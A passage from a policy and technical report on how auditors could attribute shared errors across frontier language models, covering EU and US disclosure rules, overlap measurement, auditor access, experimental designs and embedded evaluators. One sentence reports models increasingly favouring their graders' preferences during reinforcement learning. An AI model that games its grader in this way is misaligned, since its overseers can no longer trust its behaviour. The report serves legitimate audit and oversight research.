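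Each of the three families includes a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but any two of these models differ in corpus, architecture and post-training, so they don't provide a controlled comparison. A researcher could, however, measure the overlap between the three corpora and then train small models of the same design on each one.

Open projects also leave gaps. Islam and Zaman found that OLMo 3's documentation described its crawling and mix of subjects better than OLMo 2's did, but no longer met their criterion for dependencies on other models. A researcher would need a record of those dependencies to trace inherited errors.

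### The EU's public summary

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models released earlier. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form.

The template covers every stage of training, and the Commission lists scientific research among the template's purposes, but it requires far too little detail to calculate overlap. Companies don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of text only as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The blogger Kieran Maynard points out that this puts Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with 3 billion parameters in the same range.

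The most promising item is a list of the top 10% of domain names a company crawled, ranked by how much text each supplied. Comparing two companies' lists would show which large sites both had used, but not how much text each company had taken from them. The list also leaves out anything that came through Common Crawl, because the template treats that as a public dataset.

The template is better on lineage. A company has to name any base model it modified and any general-purpose model on the market it used to generate training text. Models used to clean or enrich data are exempt, so a developer that selected web pages using Llama 3's ratings, as users of FineWeb-Edu do, probably wouldn't have to disclose that use of Llama.

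Companies often give vaguer answers than the form calls for. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
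| Most-crawled websites | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories | Kinds of site, and "domains such as .com, .org, and .net" |
| Private datasets | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| Models that generated training text | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6; unnamed internal and third-party models | Kinds of model, such as "large language models (LLM)" |

Both companies used Common Crawl, but Alder and Birch did too, so knowing this does little to help attribution. Knowing the names of OpenAI's three named teacher models is more useful, because an error in Astra could come from GPT-5.6. The unnamed third-party models are a problem because a rival may have used the same ones.

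The summaries also don't show how the training data changed between releases. OpenAI applies its summary for Astra to all later releases "in the model lifecycle." OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2*, a model from December 2025, has the same box ticked for the amount of text as Astra's summary, so nobody can tell from the two documents whether the corpus grew.

### Enforcement since August 2026

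Developers were slow to start publishing summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to assess in January 2026, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It rated Apertus's summary the best, so the template doesn't prevent a developer from writing an informative one. The worst was a data sheet for Microsoft's Phi-4, which may not have been intended as an official summary. Where the template asks about the use of public data, the data sheet contains the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information."

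On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and reports that one set went to more than 30 companies, which had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

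The number of summaries has risen quickly. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 in early August. By December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 models that still seemed to lack one. The content has improved less. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no company had listed the specific websites it crawled and that most did not say which version of Common Crawl they used.

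Those two omissions seem the easiest for the AI Office to correct. If developers named the Common Crawl version they used, outsiders would at least know which pages a developer could have taken from it, though not which ones the developer kept after filtering. However, the office won't check whether a company trained on particular works, and it can't use the template to demand proportions the template doesn't require.

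### Confidential documents and American laws

The AI Act also requires technical documentation, which a company must give the AI Office on request. The documentation covers architecture, number of parameters, training compute, design choices, and the origin, selection and quantity of the data. With these files from several companies, the office could fill in much of the table of six disclosures. It still couldn't calculate overlap from descriptions alone, and outsiders wouldn't see the files.

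Since January 2026, California's training-data transparency act has required a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system, including their sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as general, without details of individual datasets. xAI sued to block the law at the end of December 2025, arguing among other things that it would force the company to give up trade secrets. Even the level of detail in dispute would not be enough for attribution.

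California and New York also have laws specifically on frontier models, which mainly cover safety plans and serious incidents. California's law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so a company that acknowledges it is covered reveals that at least one of its models exceeded that threshold.

| Legal requirement | Who sees the information | Closest item to corpus overlap | Enough to calculate it? |
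|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Everyone | Large public datasets and most-crawled websites | No |
| EU technical documentation | AI Office | Origin, selection and quantity of data | No, without the texts or hashes of them |
| California training-data act | Everyone | Sources or owners of datasets | No |
| California frontier-model act | Everyone, apart from some reports to the state | None | No |
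| New York's RAISE Act | Everyone, apart from some reports to the state | None | No |

### Overlap figures that reveal no text

Developers object that detailed disclosure would expose trade secrets, invite copyright claims and show attackers where to plant false text. The Commission partly accepted the trade-secret objection when it decided not to require the exact data mix. But researchers studying shared errors don't need the exact mix if they can get the overlap between two developers' corpora as a single percentage.

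To produce that percentage, both developers would run the same software on their training data. The software converts each text into a hash, a number that is always the same for the same text but can't be turned back into it. It then selects a fingerprint of, say, 10,000 hashes, favouring texts that make up more of the training. With a method called weighted MinHash, the expected share of positions at which two fingerprints match is

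$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(w_i^A, w_i^B)}{\sum_i \max(w_i^A, w_i^B)} = \frac{O}{2-O}$$

The second step holds because each developer's fractions $w_i$ sum to 1. Alder and Cedar have an overlap of 75%, so their fingerprints would match at about 60% of positions, while Alder's and Birch's would match at about 8%. With 10,000 positions, the standard error on the 60% is half a percentage point. Builders of open corpora already use similar fingerprints to find near-duplicate pages, so the calculation would take very little compute compared with training.

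Publishing the fingerprints would still carry some copyright risk, because a newspaper could hash its own articles and look for matches. The developers could prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation, having a neutral party compare the results, and publishing only the percentage. This would suit researchers better than rights holders, who want to know about their own works. The EU summary exists largely for rights holders, which helps explain why its template covers websites and licences but not proportions.

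A developer could also act without a rival's cooperation by publishing its overlap with a fixed public corpus $R$. This sets limits on the overlap between any two developers that do so:

$$O(A,R) + O(B,R) - 1 \;\le\; O(A,B) \;\le\; 1 - |O(A,R) - O(B,R)|$$

If two developers' training data each overlap with $R$ by 80%, they must overlap with each other by at least 60%, but if each overlaps with $R$ by only 40%, their overlap with each other could be anything from 0 to 100%. More reference corpora would narrow the range, but a developer that published its overlap with a hundred specialised corpora would reveal most of its data mix.

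Exact hashes would miss copies of a page that the developers had extracted with different programs, though also hashing web addresses would catch some of these. Neither method would detect a reworded false claim.

For particular shared errors, developers could publish a simpler count of how many training documents contain each wrong answer. Researchers could send Alder and Birch a list of wrong answers that both models give, and each developer could search its training data for them. Suppose Alder finds the wrong treaty date in 300 documents and Birch finds it in none. Shared web pages would then be a poor explanation for this error. Birch's model might have learned the date from a teacher model whose outputs Birch didn't search, learned it from a document that worded it differently, or guessed it.

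## What access auditors would need to run the comparison

Developers may be willing to show an auditor what they won't publish. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts such access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each token. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its parameters, and fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

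Casper and colleagues were writing about safety audits of existing models. None of their levels of access lets an auditor have a new model trained, which attribution also requires.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Measure agreement; vary prompts and tools | Does the system prompt or a tool cause a shared error? |
| Weights, including the base model | Test each stage of training; give several base models the same post-training | Did the error arise before or after post-training? |
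| Training data and code | Measure overlap; search for wrong answers; trace teachers | Could a shared text or teacher have caused the error? |
| New training runs | Train the missing models | How much does one factor add to agreement? |

Auditors would need at least query access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this kind of access partly because the answers come from the actual system under audit. Query access is enough for ranking models, but as Casper and colleagues point out, auditors can't use it to study a filter separately from the model behind it.

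Access to checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, helps auditors find out when a behaviour appeared. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the preferences of whatever graded them as reinforcement learning continued. Auditors could also use checkpoints to find out when a shared factual error appeared, but not which examples or rewards had produced it.

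Weights and training data are much more useful together. If Alder and Birch both gave an auditor their base models and post-training recipes, the auditor could apply Alder's recipe to Birch's base model and Birch's recipe to Alder's. That would fill the two empty cells in the original Alder and Birch table without any new pretraining. Somebody would still have to pretrain more models to separate the effect of a base model's corpus from the effect of its architecture.

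### Twenty-four small models

Suppose Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood each let a neutral facility train models on a sample of their pretraining text. The facility uses two public architectures and trains three models for every combination of corpus and architecture, each with a different seed. That makes $4 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ runs. Each model has 1 billion parameters and trains on 100 billion tokens.

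The 24 runs take about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations by the compute rule, roughly one 35,000th of the estimate for Grok 4. Under the earlier assumptions about chips and rental prices, that is 10,000 chip-hours, or $20,000. This figure is probably too low, because DataDecide's 1,050 models took more than ten times as many chip-hours as the same calculation predicts. A few hundred thousand dollars would be a safer budget.

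Each developer should calculate a hash of every text and keep the texts whose hashes fall in the lowest half percent of possible values, with all their repeats. A text that both developers have then ends up in both samples or in neither. Random sampling would lose most of this overlap. If two developers had identical corpora of 20 trillion tokens and each drew half a percent at random, only about half a percent of one sample would also be in the other. The models would then share almost no training data, and the facility would wrongly find that sharing a corpus had no effect. If the samples differ in length, the facility can repeat the shorter ones.

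The 24 models form 276 pairs. The percentages below are invented and show how often two models give the same wrong answer to a question they both miss.

| | Same architecture | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Same corpus | 66% (24 pairs) | 63% (36 pairs) |
| Different corpora | 57% (108 pairs) | 55% (108 pairs) |

Here a shared corpus adds 9 points of agreement when the architecture is the same and 8 when it isn't, while a shared architecture adds 2 or 3. The design can also estimate the corpus coefficient $\beta_d$. The four corpora form six pairs with different amounts of overlap, so the facility can measure how steeply agreement rises with overlap, up to models trained on the same corpus. With only four corpora, the estimate would be rough.

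The design treats each corpus as a single factor, so if Alder's corpus includes web pages that Birch's model rewrote, that model's influence will count as an effect of the corpus. The models being compared also have no post-training, and the two public architectures may differ less than the developers' own.

Sampling limits which errors the design can explain. A false claim on 20 pages of a 20-trillion-token corpus would appear, on average, on a tenth of a page in the sample, so most samples would omit it. A misconception found on 10,000 pages would still be on about 50. The experiment could be fairly informative about popular misconceptions but nearly useless for obscure facts, which frontier models may well learn from a handful of pages. Like other experiments on small models, it also can't show how large the effect is in GPT or Claude.

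### How seeds limit what the design can detect

Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top of the range that Magnusson and colleagues found at this size. Each corpus has six models, so the difference between two corpora has a standard error of

$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6}} \approx 1.15 \text{ points}$$

The true difference has to be about 3.5 points for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The two architectures have 12 models each, so the smallest detectable difference between them is about 2.4 points. Halving these figures takes four times as many runs.

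Agreement is easier to measure in one respect, because some of the chance variation cancels out. A training seed might happen to make one of Alder's models agree a little more with every other model. This raises its agreement with Alder's other models and with Birch's by the same amount, and the formula for the effect of a shared corpus subtracts one from the other. Only chance similarity between particular pairs of models remains. If that also had a standard deviation of 2 points, the design could detect a corpus effect of about 2 points for any two developers. Researchers could check this assumption beforehand on DataDecide's public models.

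### Changing one ingredient in a developer's own pipeline

A second design would test the factors that the small models leave out. Suppose Alder and Birch buy post-training examples from the same vendor, and an auditor wants to know whether this makes their models' mistakes more alike. Each developer runs its usual post-training three times from a saved base model, then three more times with the vendor's examples replaced by others of the same length. The auditor chooses the replacements and the seeds.

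The developers have to repeat even the unchanged version, because a released model might be the best of several attempts. Comparing that model with an ordinary run would mix the effect of the vendor with the effect of selecting the best attempt.

Each developer now has models with and without the vendor's examples, so the auditor can compare all four combinations. The results are again invented:

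| | Birch with vendor | Birch without vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Alder with vendor | 60% | 54% |
| Alder without vendor | 54% | 54% |

Agreement falls by 6 points when either developer drops the vendor and doesn't fall further when both do. One would expect this if the two models had learned the same mistakes from the vendor. If the vendor's examples had only made Alder's model worse in ways that Birch's model didn't share, dropping them would change agreement by about the same amount whether or not Birch still used them.

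The auditor needs only the models' answers, so the developers can keep their weights, code and data private. The same design can also measure the effect of a teacher or a reward. But it measures the effect only within these two pipelines, so the vendor might matter more or less at Google or Alibaba.

This design also costs more than the first. If one post-training run took a thousandth of Grok 4's computation, 12 runs would cost about $8 million at the earlier prices. If a developer had spent half of a Grok-sized budget on reinforcement learning, repeating that stage once would cost about $350 million. In that case, the auditor would have to use a smaller model from the same family instead, or run only a short stretch of training from a late checkpoint.

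In one partial precedent, outsiders influenced a training experiment inside a developer, though they could only make recommendations. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors reviewed these experiments instead of repeating them, because few organisations other than major AI companies have the infrastructure to run them. The assessors' advice changed the final training procedure.

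### Measuring overlap without exchanging text

An auditor could calculate corpus overlap from the fingerprints described earlier, but two developers can also do it without a third party. Private set intersection lets them find out how many items their lists have in common while keeping the other items secret. One common version works like this:

1. Both developers turn each item into a number $h$ with the same hash function.
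2. Alder raises its numbers to a secret power $a$, and Cedar raises its own to a secret power $b$. Both keep only the remainder after dividing by an agreed large prime, and exchange the results.
3. Each developer raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power, shuffles them, and sends them back.
4. They count the matches. An item on both lists gives the same final number, because $(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a$.

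For example, let $h = 3$, $a = 2$, $b = 5$ and the prime be 23. Alder sends 9, which Cedar turns into 8. Cedar sends 13, which Alder also turns into 8. With a prime hundreds of digits long, neither side can feasibly work backwards to the other's list. Because of the shuffling, they learn how many items match but not which ones.

For two fingerprints of 10,000 hashes, this would take seconds. For a billion pages on each side, a rough estimate is a day or two on a single processor core and about 100 gigabytes of traffic. The method is fairly mature. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (2024), which is about removing duplicates from text held by several parties, cites a 2014 paper on sets of a billion elements.

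Private set intersection doesn't stop a developer from lying about its list. Alder could leave out pirated books, for example, and the overlap would look slightly lower. A developer could also run the comparison twice, adding one document the second time, to find out whether its rival has that document. Allowing only one comparison and rounding the result would make this much harder.

The search suggested earlier for particular wrong answers could follow a protocol from *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024). In that protocol, a developer and an outside party together measure how much of a test appears in the training data, then publish the statistics but not the data.

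### Training on text that nobody may read

The first design also requires the developers to hand over actual text. One way to protect it is a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The auditor and the four developers would first agree on the training program. The enclave loads it, and the chip produces a signed statement containing a hash of the program. Each developer checks the hash against the agreed version and only then sends the key to its encrypted sample. The enclave trains the models and releases their answers, but not the text or the weights.

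Cloud companies already sell machines that work this way, and Nvidia's H100 supports it. A server with eight of these chips could train one of the 1-billion-parameter models in about two days at best, so the facility wouldn't need a large cluster. The main cost may be engineering, since nobody can look at the data when a run fails. Using enclaves also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from earlier versions by measuring things like timing.

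The low-technology alternative is for auditors to work in a guarded room at the company's offices. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. They also describe a scheme in which auditors develop tests on mock versions of a model and its data, then submit the tests to be run on the real ones. Both approaches suit an audit of one company better than a comparison, because Birch is unlikely to send its corpus to a room at Alder's headquarters.

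### Checking that a run used the declared data

If the facility trains the models itself, it knows which text they learned from. In the second design, the developers do the training, so the auditor needs to check that Alder left out the vendor's examples.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a method called proof of learning. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records the data it used between each checkpoint and the next. The auditor picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and sees whether the result is close to the checkpoint at the end. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers in slightly different ways.

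Repeating every interval would cost as much as the original run, but a sample can be enough. If a developer used undeclared data in a fraction $q$ of the intervals, the chance of catching it with $k$ random checks is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

With $q = 5\%$ and 60 checks, the chance of detection is about 95%. If the run has 1,000 intervals, the checks add 6% to its compute. A developer that used undeclared data in only one interval would escape detection 94% of the time. A developer that faked the checkpoints might also escape, since the auditor has to tolerate small differences.

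*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds two safeguards. The developer commits to its random seed in advance, which makes it harder to construct a false record afterwards. Models also briefly fit recent training text unusually well, so the auditor can use a checkpoint to test whether a passage was among the data just before it. In the paper's experiments, these methods caught every previously published attack on proof of learning. Still, *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) called research on such proofs "nascent," and they remain the least mature of the three techniques. A proof for one of the auditor's runs also can't show that the sample Alder supplied matches the data it used for its commercial model. To check that, the auditor would need records from the original training.

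### What existing arrangements allow

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. They tested finished models through an API, with some safeguards relaxed, so they could find differences between GPT and Claude but not explain them.

Newer arrangements give evaluators much deeper access, but to one company at a time. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded" evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun this work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but no access to customer data, legally privileged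 material or model architecture. The first design could work around the restriction on model architecture because it uses public architectures.

OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that offer model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo also gets computing power for independent testing, but the quoted terms don't mention training new models. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News) reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

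METR has agreements with both companies, but the safeguards that make it acceptable to each developer also prevent it from comparing their training data. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of the team at Anthropic. Anthropic also withholds its architecture from evaluators because they may work for other companies.

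The White House accord of September 2026 has the same gap. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to have an external auditor or evaluator check whether its safety controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, and could agree there on a format for overlap figures. California's frontier-model act also works company by company, requiring each developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators.

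The European Commission has the strongest powers for a comparison. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models from several developers, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It may use these powers only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and the Act doesn't mention ordering a developer to train a new model. To justify a comparison, the office would have to argue that correlated errors are a systemic risk, an argument that would have some basis if hospitals and banks all rely on a few models.

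Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a fuller system with four levels of assurance. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the top two aren't yet feasible. Under this system, auditors would see training processes, model internals and how a company allocates computing power, but each audit would still examine a single company.

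| Arrangement | Developers compared together | Deepest access | New training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic tests, 2025 | Two | Queries | No |
| METR at Anthropic | One | Internal systems, without architecture | None announced |
| OpenAI's four assessors | One | Checkpoints, code and training data | None announced |
| White House accord | One | Up to each company and its auditor | Not required |
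| EU AI Office | Possibly several | Source code and documentation | No stated power |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | One | Model internals and training processes | Not proposed |

None of these arrangements covers several developers and also includes new training runs. The second design could still begin within OpenAI's existing scheme, whose assessors already work with checkpoints and training data, if the company agreed to one extra experiment. That experiment would show how one training ingredient affects OpenAI's models. The assessors could also put the same questions to Claude or Gemini through an API and measure how the change affects the OpenAI models' agreement with them, if the other developers' terms of service allow it.

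### Secrets and competition law

Competition law generally restricts exchanges of information that would help rivals coordinate. If Alder and Birch learned that they license the same newspaper archives, for example, they could agree to pay less for them. An audit that passes each developer's data to a neutral facility and returns only a percentage carries much less risk, particularly if everyone gets the figure at the same time. Companies considering a merger already use separate teams to examine each other's secrets. Developers would probably still want approval from competition authorities before taking part, and a reluctant developer could use the law as an excuse.

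Confidentiality may be the harder problem. METR was free to share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Developers might well redact evidence about which training ingredients matter for the same reason. A causal estimate is hard to check without its method and data, so an auditor should get the developer's permission before the first run to publish the design, the agreement rates and the margins of error.

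The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. Every model in the second design would be unreleased, so OpenAI could block publication of the entire result. Apollo has better terms. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

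Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. A facility with samples from four corpora would attract thieves, and rights holders might sue to obtain the samples. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. But Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rivals regularly try to hire them. The facility could also delete the samples after training, but then the experiment could not be repeated.

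### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in or depend financially on a company they evaluate. Yet its first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors regardless of what they find, and some decline the payment. NDTV reports that both companies choose who reviews them.

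Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one for financial auditors in the United States. Such a body could also commission comparisons, since it wouldn't depend on contracts with any one company.

If four developers split the bill, the auditor would depend less on any one of them, and each would have a reason to object if the design favoured a rival. But all four might prefer some answers to others. If shared web text caused most shared errors, no single company would look responsible, whereas evidence of undisclosed distillation could expose one of them to a lawsuit. The auditor should therefore publish its planned analysis before seeing any results, and funding from outside the industry would also help. METR has raised commitments of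 about $71 million, far more than the computing for the first design would cost, but it would still need the four developers' permission to use their text.
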